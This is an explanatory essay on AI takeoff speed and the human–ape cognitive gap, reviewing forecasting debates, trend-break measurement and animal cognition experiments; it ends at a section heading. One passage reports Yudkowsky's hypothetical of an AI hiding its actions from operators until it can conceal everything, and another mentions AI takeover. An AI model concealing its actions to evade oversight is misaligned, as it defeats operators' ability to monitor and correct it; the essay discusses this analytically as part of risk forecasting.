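# Is Intelligence Discontinuous? The Human–Ape Gap and the Possibility of Sudden Jumps in AI

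## What counts as a jump in intelligence

Humans and chimpanzees have similar genes and brains built from the same parts, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if a modest biological change was enough to produce this difference, intelligence in general may have a threshold past which ability rises steeply. On this view, AI research could also cross that threshold and move quickly from weak systems to very strong ones.

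A well-known statement of the argument appears in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Building a nuclear reactor takes nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and an understanding of heat, and natural selection never trained any animal on these. Yudkowsky argues that humans can learn them all because chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans happened to shape a brain with general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including new ones. He infers that somewhere among the possible designs for a mind, a small change brings a very large gain. Christiano answers that AI developers select almost entirely for usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzees.

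A more cautious version comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI. Its collection of arguments for sudden progress, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), describes the human case with an important qualification, as a jump "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". Katja Grace began the collection in February 2018, and explained why the question matters in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). She thought a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely than a takeover with one.

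### Non-linear, discontinuous, fast

People use the word "jump" for several things that can occur separately.

A relation is non-linear when equal steps of input give unequal steps of output. Compound interest, for example, adds more money each year at the same rate, but its growth is predictable. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure well above its past trend. Progress is fast when it takes little calendar time, and it can be fast without being discontinuous. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

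The everyday sense of "discontinuous" also differs from the mathematical one. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that one can model even the most abrupt AI scenario as a continuous function. Yudkowsky agrees that physics is continuous, but says its results need not look smooth to people. So it is more useful to ask how a new data point compares with the trend before it.

In the invented figures below, Series A doubles every year. Series B also doubles every year except year 4, when it rises sixteenfold.

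| Year | Series A | Doublings in A since year 0 | Series B | Doublings in B since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 128 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 256 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 512 | 9 |

On a linear scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, series A looks nearly flat and then shoots up, with just over half of its total rise in the final year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same numbers form a straight line. A linear scale can also hide a real break. The only one in series B, a gain of 120 in year 4, looks small on a linear graph beside the ordinary gain of 256 in year 6, but it stands out on a logarithmic graph.

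A threshold is a level of some input at which a small further increase causes a large change in output. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the one before. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and runs for 5,000 generations, about 7 neutrons remain when the multiple is 0.999, and there are about 148,000 when it is 1.001. The relation is continuous, so multiples between these two give results in between. A multiple of exactly 1 leaves 1,000 neutrons, and 1.0001 gives about 1,650. But an engineer who could only adjust the multiple in steps of 0.002 would see the reaction die out at one setting and grow rapidly at the next.

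### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. In series B, the measure doubles four times in year 4, after doubling once a year before that, so the discontinuity is three years.

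AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years' expected progress as a moderate discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years' as a large one. Its researchers subtract the elapsed time so that late progress doesn't count as a jump. If a field stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the baseline, including whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and when it began. Suppose we extend series A, which doubles every year, to year 12. It gains about 186 units a year on average over its first eleven years, then 2,048 in year 12, which is eleven years' worth of progress at the earlier average. A researcher who had assumed a linear trend would therefore report a ten-year discontinuity, even though the growth rate never changed.

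AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases. Its researchers choose between trends by judgement, and they call a discontinuity "robust" only if it departs clearly from an established trend rather than a noisy or sparse one.

AI Impacts' collection of arguments illustrates the method with computer chess. It uses the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and finds a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. A later AI Impacts case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. Both estimates fall short of the ten-year threshold, though the jump stands out in an otherwise very regular series.

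This measure isn't useful when the first example of something appears. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting. The number of reactors a species has built also starts at zero, so it can't be used to measure the size of the human–ape gap. It can only show a difference in kind (having a capacity that others lack), where a broader measure, such as the energy a population controls, might show a difference in degree (having more of a shared capacity). AI Impacts argues that any new capacity that matters should also change some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

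### From inputs to ability to effect

AI Impacts concludes that faster hardware caused part of the chess jump. Around the time that Deep Rybka 3, a strong new program, took the lead, the Swedish association also moved some programs to a much faster computer. On the graph, the effect of the new hardware looked like a sudden improvement in chess programming.

Inputs such as computing power ("compute") and ideas produce cognitive ability, and ability produces effects on the world. A jump can arise at either step, or build up across both without any threshold. For example, if ability rises with the square of inputs, and effects rise with the cube of ability, then doubling the inputs multiplies the effects by 64.

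Yudkowsky's example for the link from inputs to ability is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. He says it contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano suspects that spending explains much of this, since a large team had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on, but he admits he does not know the history in detail.

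A small difference in ability can completely change how an AI behaves. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but an AI that could hide everything might act at once. A large gain in ability can also have little effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when trials and approvals take up most of the time. It is therefore harder than it looks to predict real-world effects from a steady trend in ability. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that extending a line on a graph does not reveal which height on it corresponds to which real-world outcome.

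Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" and less than 10 per cent of the human impact. Nobody measured those percentages, but the contrast is fair. It shows that a small difference in brains can accompany a large difference in impact, but not that individual intelligence rose steeply. AI Impacts raises the possibility that much of the rise in impact came from groups, through innovations such as language.

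### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff is slow if weaker AI transforms the world for a long period first, though this period may last only a few years. It is fast if there is no such period.

People use "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" to mean different things. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because people who argued for one or the other kept meaning something he had not expected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the terms by duration alone. As Kokotajlo summarises his scheme for AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff with plenty of warning would be moderate for Bostrom but slow for Christiano. The French AI safety centre CeSIA stresses in its textbook that speed is also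 separate from continuity, so even a fast takeoff could be continuous.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than anyone's impression of a graph. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 3 per cent Christiano took as normal. Even in a slow takeoff, the world would already be very strange before the fastest growth began.

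The test measures how quickly growth accelerates. If each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before (sixteen years, then eight, four, two and one), the world passes. If each takes a thirtieth as long (thirty years, one year, twelve days), the world fails, even though the growth curve can be perfectly smooth. Past growth doesn't guarantee a pass either. Kokotajlo looked for past periods in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the estimates for those millennia are sparse.

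Yudkowsky objects to using output at all. He expects world output to stay near its trend until a powerful AI abruptly ends the world, because regulation and slow adoption hold output back regardless of what the technology can do. Even flawless machine translation would leave legal barriers to trade and migration in place, and a self-driving car still needs permission to use the road. A laboratory prototype could meanwhile become far more capable than anything on sale. On this view, Christiano's test would give the result "fast", but the years of ordinary growth beforehand would not show how AI ability had developed.

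This is a persuasive criticism of using output to measure ability, since output is several steps removed from ability. But it gives no reason by itself to expect ability to jump. Christiano accepts part of the criticism. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. He also suggests other measures, such as how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls, or how the quality of results changes when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky is not persuaded, and doubts that anyone can say what belongs on the vertical axis of a graph of "real actual AI progress".

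### Is there one scale to jump on?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since taken that doubt much further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject the "linear model of intelligence", the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single line from less to more intelligent. "Linear" describes this ranking, not the speed of progress. Someone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence also needs the ranking, because without it there is no quantity to grow.

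They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there is no neutral way to list the many possible goals and environments or decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might give a very different score. IQ tests don't solve this problem. Even if scores on them go along with wider abilities in humans, the same may not be true of AI, so beating the human average does not show that a language model matches humans in general. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and oddly poor at others.

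Whether a system's overall intelligence seems to jump can depend mostly on how its abilities are weighted. Suppose a system has two abilities and is tested three times. One ability scores 10, 11 and 12, and the other scores 1, 1 and 20. If the first ability gets nine-tenths of the weight, the overall scores are 9.1, 10.0 and 12.8. If it gets one-tenth, they are 1.9, 2.0 and 19.2. The weights matter less when abilities move together, and if every ability rose at once, almost any weighting would show it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a single score loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak.

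In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection, citing a paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis as one example. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, but reply that this is also true of animal intelligence, and there is still a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans, whatever limits and bottlenecks the AI had.

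The logic of the reply is sound. If one mind does better than another at everything of interest, it comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this sort of comparison when they grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. But the reply assumes that humans outperform apes across the board, which has to be tested by experiment. The two sides also disagree about what to expect from AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system that is far ahead of humans at some things and behind at others is much more likely than one that beats humans at virtually everything.

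An AI system with uneven abilities could jump in one ability while its other scores stayed on trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. It recommends tracking several indicators at once, including the length of task that AI agents can complete alone, results on private tests, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

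## Do human minds differ from ape minds in kind or in degree?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference between human and animal minds was immense but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He argued that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in animals, at least in an early form. An ape that could judge its own case, he said, would admit that it used stones to break open nuts but had never thought of shaping one into a tool. Darwin allowed that a few powers, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, might be unique to humans. But he suggested that even these could be side effects of other advanced faculties, which came mainly from the long use of a highly developed language.

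If humans have a capacity that apes lack altogether, gaining that capacity is a natural candidate for the threshold between ape and human intelligence. If humans only have more of what apes have, any threshold must be somewhere else, for example in what groups can do when each member has a modest advantage.

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) disputes Darwin's view, shared by most researchers who compare animal minds, that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Penn and colleagues accept that animals learn and use relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike or one object being nearer than another. But they argue that only humans reinterpret these relations in terms of the roles that things play in them. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest and a doghouse look nothing alike. This similarity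 between the pairs is a higher-order relation, meaning a relation between relations. Roles also distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which have the same people and the same verb. Penn and colleagues call their proposal the relational reinterpretation hypothesis. They think that reinterpreting relations in this way partly explains human language, causal reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe.

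Their claim is less absolute than their title. They describe a difference in how closely human and animal minds approximate a physical symbol system, an AI research term for a system that builds structures out of symbols and manipulates them by rule. They also accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. The psychologist Edward Wasserman thought they were too quick to dismiss what animals can do. In his commentary, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he objected that they argued for a difference in kind and then described one of degree, and asked whether they could claim both.

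Penn and colleagues replied that they meant a gap between species now alive. If every organism that ever lived were still alive, they wrote, there would be no significant discontinuity. This position is consistent, because the machinery behind a capacity such as analogy could vary by degree while the capacity itself appeared only once that machinery was good enough. Humans could then be the only living animals that have it. But nobody has scored animals on the machinery itself, only on tasks, so such a cut-off remains a guess.

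Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues claim in *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* that a formal definition of continuity settles the debate in favour of Penn and colleagues. A definition can show exactly what the two sides disagree about, but which side is right still depends on what animals can do, and the experiments on that are hard to interpret.

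### Same, different, and the relation between them

The simplest test of relational thinking is the same-different task. An experimenter shows an animal two pictures and trains it to respond one way if they match and another way if they do not. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have all passed.

The relational match-to-sample task adds a step. The animal first sees a sample, say two identical pictures, AA. It then chooses between BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its two pictures match each other, as the sample's do. If the sample is EF, the right answer is GH rather than JJ. None of the sample's pictures reappears among the choices, so the animal can't succeed by looking for a familiar one. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with two-picture samples. By 2008 baboons had passed with as few as three or four pictures, and pigeons with sixteen.

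Many researchers regarded this task as the root of analogical reasoning. Penn and colleagues disagree, because an animal could pass without comparing relations. It could estimate how varied the sample is and pick the choice with similar variety. This strategy reduces each display to a single quantity and ignores which items it contains.

One measure of variety is entropy, which comes from information theory:

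$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the display that picture $i$ takes up, and the result is in bits. If all the pictures are identical, the only share is 1 and the entropy is zero. If all sixteen differ, each share is 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits.

| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 16 identical pictures | 0 |
| 8 identical pictures and 8 others, all different | 2.5 |
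| 16 different pictures | 4 |
| 2 identical pictures | 0 |
| 2 different pictures | 1 |

Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, trained six baboons to distinguish arrays of sixteen identical icons from arrays of sixteen different ones. The baboons could also do this with new icons. When shown mixed arrays, the baboons gave answers that depended on how varied the icons were, and entropy described this pattern better than several other measures. Tests with misaligned or blurred icons suggested that the baboons were not just responding to how orderly the arrays looked.

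The more telling experiment used relational matching. In *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001), Fagot, Wasserman and Young trained two baboons with displays of sixteen pictures and gave two humans similar training. Both species learned the task and succeeded with new pictures. The researchers then cut the sample from sixteen pictures to two. This barely affected the humans. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

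Entropy accounts for this lopsided result. Two identical icons have an entropy of zero, just as sixteen do, so they look the same to an animal that judges variety. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, while sixteen different icons have 4, so the pair is much closer to "same." For anyone with the ordinary concept of difference, icons are either different or not, regardless of how many there are. Baboons would perform at chance only if their dividing line between low and high variety fell near 1 bit, which the entropy account allows but does not predict.

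Fagot and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than Penn and colleagues later did from the same four subjects. They thought the baboons had discriminated a relation between relations, that entropy might underlie the concepts of same and different, and that humans might use additional processes. Human answers in such tasks also shift with the amount of variety, though most people distinguish sharply between no variety and any variety. So humans seem to share the baboons' sense of variety and to have something else as well.

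Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming replied to Penn and colleagues with evidence from rhesus monkeys. These monkeys learned to judge whether two pictures were the same, but failed relational matching over thousands of trials, while chimpanzees passed it. If a sense of variety were enough for both tasks, the monkeys should have passed both. In one experiment, Flemming's monkeys learned the same-different task with six pictures and kept their accuracy when he reduced the number to two, without the lopsidedness seen in the baboons. Thompson and Flemming concluded that apes, unlike monkeys, can recode a relation as something like a symbol.

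Penn and colleagues answered that relational matching with two pictures may just require a finer sense of variety or more processing capacity, which some species have and others lack. They also pointed out that the entropy of two different pictures is still above zero, so even a chimpanzee's success needn't involve roles. That is a fair defence, but if animals could pass or fail the task for reasons unrelated to roles, neither outcome supports the hypothesis about roles. The baboon result is good evidence about how two baboons solved a problem, but weak evidence about chimpanzees. It also doesn't show the limit of what baboons can do, since in 2011 Joël Fagot and Thompson reported that baboons could pass relational matching with two-picture displays. Their finding also weakens the distinction that Thompson and Flemming had drawn between apes and monkeys.

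Transfer from one task to another is more revealing. In an experiment by Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair, baboons had to treat two objects as the same if both were food or both were not. Although they had already passed a visual version of the task and learned to sort food from other objects, they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to answer correctly 80 per cent of the time on new pairs. The baboons eventually learned the rule, but an animal with a general concept of sameness should have applied it much sooner.

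### Analogies and models

The claim of a difference in kind is strongest for analogy. According to Penn and colleagues, the only evidence that any nonhuman animal can reason by analogy comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, in experiments published in 1981. She judged geometric analogies, such as "a large blue triangle is to a small blue triangle as a large yellow crescent is to a small yellow crescent." She also judged analogies based on how objects are used, such as "a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener."

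Researchers later retested Sarah on the geometric analogies and found that she was counting changes. She treated altering a figure's colour and shape as equivalent to altering its size and filling, because each involved two changes, whereas a human would see them as different. Nobody has repeated the padlock-and-key test with Sarah or any other animal, and her long experience with the objects makes her success difficult to interpret. Thompson and Flemming still count it as a real analogy, but they agree that it is the only case of its kind.

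Experiments with scale models had a similar outcome. Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues let seven chimpanzees watch an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a one-seventh scale model of a room or enclosure, then search the full-size space for the real can. In a version that rewarded only a correct first search, six of the seven did better than chance, but they could have done this by matching each miniature object to its full-size counterpart. When the hiding places all looked alike and only position could guide the search, two of the seven succeeded. Even those two may have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot in the full-size space, since the four locations never changed.

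Kuhlmeier and a colleague pointed out that children under five sometimes fail the fully relational version as well. Penn and colleagues replied that all normal five-year-olds pass. Wasserman adds that nobody yet knows which experiences prepare a child for relational thought, and that animals given those experiences might go further than anyone has seen. This is speculative, but it weakens the inference from "no ape has done this" to "no ape could". Penn and colleagues go further than that inference and claim "compelling evidence of an absence". Their evidence is mostly a series of animal successes that a simpler strategy could explain, which defeats the case for analogy in animals but doesn't show that the capacity is absent. Penn and colleagues answered critics who called their hypothesis untestable by proposing non-verbal experiments that could refute it.

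Even if the failures are all genuine, they may not have one cause. The philosophers Michael Tetzlaff and Peter Carruthers objected to Penn and colleagues that guessing someone's beliefs, or inferring an unseen physical force, does not involve relations among relations. They think humans have several distinctive learning mechanisms. The idea that one modest change separated humans from other apes fits well with a single missing capacity, but less well with several independent ones, because each would need its own evolutionary history.

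### One set of tests for three species

Experiments on single abilities usually involve different animals, and children of different ages, so their results are hard to combine into a profile of a species. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and had grown up in close contact with people. Each ape and child spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

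Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. In the other six, which were social, participants had to copy a solution, use or understand gestures, follow someone's gaze, or recognise what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the average proportion of correct answers.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
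|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Causality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind (gaze and intentions) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as well on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what distinguishes human adults from apes.

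The split between physical and social skills is less clear than it looks from the averages. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks: locating a reward from a rattling sound (0.85 against 0.61), locating one from the shape of a cover (0.83 against 0.68) and telling useful tools from useless ones (0.71 against 0.61). They did much worse at raking in a reward with a stick (0.23 against 0.74), a task each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children's average on causality would be 0.80 and the chimpanzees' 0.63.

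The social average also depends heavily on social learning, which makes up a third of it but was tested in only three trials. Without social learning, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 0.38 to 0.20. The children were still ahead on four of the five remaining social tasks, but a different selection of tasks could have produced a much smaller gap.

Herrmann and colleagues also noticed the causality scores and offered a second explanation, that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view, listing reasoning about unobservable causes among the things only humans do. The tests cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

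Some of the social gap may also reflect the testing, since humans designed and ran the tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks gave no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness is unlikely to explain their low scores. A harder problem is that all the children had been using language for about a year, so the tests compared apes with humans who had already begun to benefit from a culture.

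Two-year-olds don't outperform apes at every task, although Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a single human advantage assumed that humans do. Adults would surely do better at raking in a reward with a stick, so the interesting question is whether apes beat adults at anything.

The best-known candidate is a memory test that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007. A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, saw five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. He then recalled their positions and order with about 79 per cent accuracy. None of nine humans came close, and Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory capacity than adult humans.

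However, Ayumu had practised over many sessions, and the humans had not practised at all. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after training on the task. This result removes the reason for thinking that the chimpanzee's memory was superior, although one chimpanzee and two people are too few to show which species has the better memory. Differences in practice can also distort comparisons that favour humans, since people come to most laboratory tasks with years of experience in following instructions and handling unfamiliar objects.

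### How apes handle evidence

More recent experiments have cast doubt on whether another ability, reflecting on one's own reasons, is special to humans. According to Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), scholars have considered selective belief revision a hallmark of human-level rationality. The researchers gave chimpanzees a clue that one box held food, and then a clue in favour of a second box. The clues could be weak or strong. For example, an experimenter might shake a box so that something rattled, or show the animal what was inside, according to University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025).

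The chimpanzees kept their original choice when the new clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger, so they were not simply following the latest clue or sticking with their first choice. Schleihauf and colleagues found that a formal model of rational belief revision predicted this pattern.

Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a further variation that is harder to explain by simple habits. The chimpanzees heard something moving inside a box and seemed to take it for food, until the experimenter pulled out a stone. They then switched at once to the other box, although it had looked unpromising a moment earlier. The stone cancelled what the noise had suggested about the first box without adding any new clue about the second. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, said that nobody on the team had expected the animals to manage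 it.

This comes closer to a relation between relations than matching pictures does, because the chimpanzee has to take account of how one piece of evidence bears on another. Penn and colleagues could answer that the chimpanzee only needs to keep a running estimate of how likely each box is to contain food, and lower it when a stone appears. Schleihauf and colleagues argue that the chimpanzees represented and weighed the evidence explicitly. Either way, their experiment weakens the claim that only humans revise beliefs according to the strength of the evidence. It is much weaker evidence that apes can reason about roles in unfamiliar settings.

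Chimpanzees also seem to know when they are guessing. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted the offer more often when they had not seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they adjusted their choice accordingly. Jones and Call conclude that an animal can solve a disjunctive syllogism ("A or B; not A; therefore B") without language.

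A harder version gives less impressive results. An experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then reveals the contents of one cup. If that cup is empty, its partner must hold a reward, so an ideal reasoner never switches to the other pair. If it holds the reward, its partner must be empty, so an ideal reasoner always switches. A subject choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch about 66 per cent of the time.

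Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees switched in 52 per cent of the trials with an empty cup and 85 per cent of those with a full one. Both figures are on the correct side of chance but well short of certainty, especially the first. The later study *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* reports 60 and 69 per cent for a mixed group of great apes, but the chimpanzees in that group did not show the effect. Engelmann and colleagues interpreted their results to mean that chimpanzees treat an empty cup as making its partner more likely to be full, without understanding that it must be. On this interpretation, apes have a graded version of an inference that humans can make with certainty.

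Chimpanzees and children may differ more clearly in how they use social evidence. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment in which lenses made rewards look larger or smaller from different sides of a box. When a second view conflicted with their first choice, chimpanzees and five-year-old children both looked in from above before deciding, while three-year-olds did not. In another version, a partner looked into the boxes and pointed to one. If the partner disagreed with them, children of both ages tended to check again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Apes can doubt what they see, but they seem to gain much less than children do from what others see, which fits the large social gap that Herrmann and colleagues found.

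### The relatives that died out

All these experiments compare humans with living animals. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that this is why the gap looks so sharp. ("Autapomorphies" are traits that distinguish a species even from its closest relatives.) He points out in this commentary, printed with the article by Penn and colleagues, that 40,000 years ago humans shared the planet with Neanderthals and with *Homo floresiensis*, another human species. The gap between humans and their nearest living relatives would have been much smaller then. If the great apes die out, the gap will widen again without any change in human minds, because people will compare themselves with monkeys.

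Suddendorf agrees that humans probably have some distinctive mental traits, and that the hypothesis about higher-order relations may be correct, but he considers it premature to say that one trait explains all the differences. He also sees continuity between humans and great apes, because they share some abilities that other primates lack, including recognising themselves in mirrors and working out where an object has gone after someone moves it out of sight.

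Penn and colleagues accept the argument's main premise. The argument doesn't shrink the present difference, but it does limit what anyone can infer from that difference about how human intelligence arose. Suppose ten species form a series, each slightly more capable than the last, and the middle eight die out. The two survivors are nine steps apart, although no single step was large. They would be just as far apart if one step had covered most of the distance.

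Chimpanzees are also not human ancestors. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, and both have evolved since. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the crucial changes in social skills had probably not yet occurred in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its early brain growth was more like a chimpanzee's and its groups left few signs of distinct cultures. That would place the changes in the later part of human evolution, but this is inferred from bones and artefacts. Whether the new abilities came in one step or many remains unknown, because *Homo erectus* cannot be tested on the sixteen tasks.

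## How a small biological change could open a large gap

Researchers have proposed several changes that could have opened the gap between humans and other apes. The brain may have grown. It may have gained one new operation that made language possible. Or people may have become slightly better at learning from each other, enough for knowledge to build up from one generation to the next. Any of these could have started with a modest genetic change, but the explanations differ on whether individual minds suddenly became more capable or only groups did.

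### A larger primate brain

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Neuroscientists had long described it as an exception among mammals, with 100 billion neurons and an overdeveloped cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Herculano-Houzel's average count is 86 billion neurons, although *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the evidence supports no estimate more precise than 61 to 99 billion.

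"Linearly" refers to how the number of neurons rises with brain size. Larger mammal brains tend to have a lower density of neurons. If a brain triples in mass while its neuron density halves, it ends up with only 1.5 times as many neurons. Density seems to fall less in primates, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, so the same growth in brain size adds more neurons.

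The human brain follows the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected from its number of neurons, and that the share of neurons in its cortex is normal for a primate. Only the total number of neurons stands out. Humans have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

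*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found even more neurons in the brain of an African elephant, 257 billion, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, whereas the human cortex alone has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) concludes that humans owe their abilities to having more cortical neurons than any other animal.

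An older explanation was that humans have an unusually large prefrontal cortex, the region most associated with planning and abstract thought. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats early anatomical figures that put it at nearly 30 per cent of the cortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark* reports that a study directed by Herculano-Houzel found the region takes up the same relative volume, and contains the same proportion of neurons, in humans as in other primates.

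Growth of this kind might need little new genetic design, because evolution could enlarge a brain by repeating something that already existed. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment drove much of the increase in neurons among monkeys, apes and humans, though this is only a hypothesis.

More of the same brain tissue could also produce a new ability. An analogy compares two relations, so a mind that could hold only one at a time couldn't make analogies at all. Penn, in *why are we so odd?*, ranks tasks by how many relations they involve, and finds no evidence that any nonhuman animal can solve problems that combine several. But nobody has shown that the number of neurons determines how many relations a mind can combine.

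Differences among people also cast doubt on a simple threshold in neuron number. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the cortex, and in each, some adults had at least twice as many neurons as others. Counts in one study ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Whales and elephants have 6 to 11 billion, which overlaps the lower half of that range. Some of the variation may be measurement error, and different methods give different totals. But if much of the variation is real, people learn to talk with very different numbers of cortical neurons.

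### One new operation

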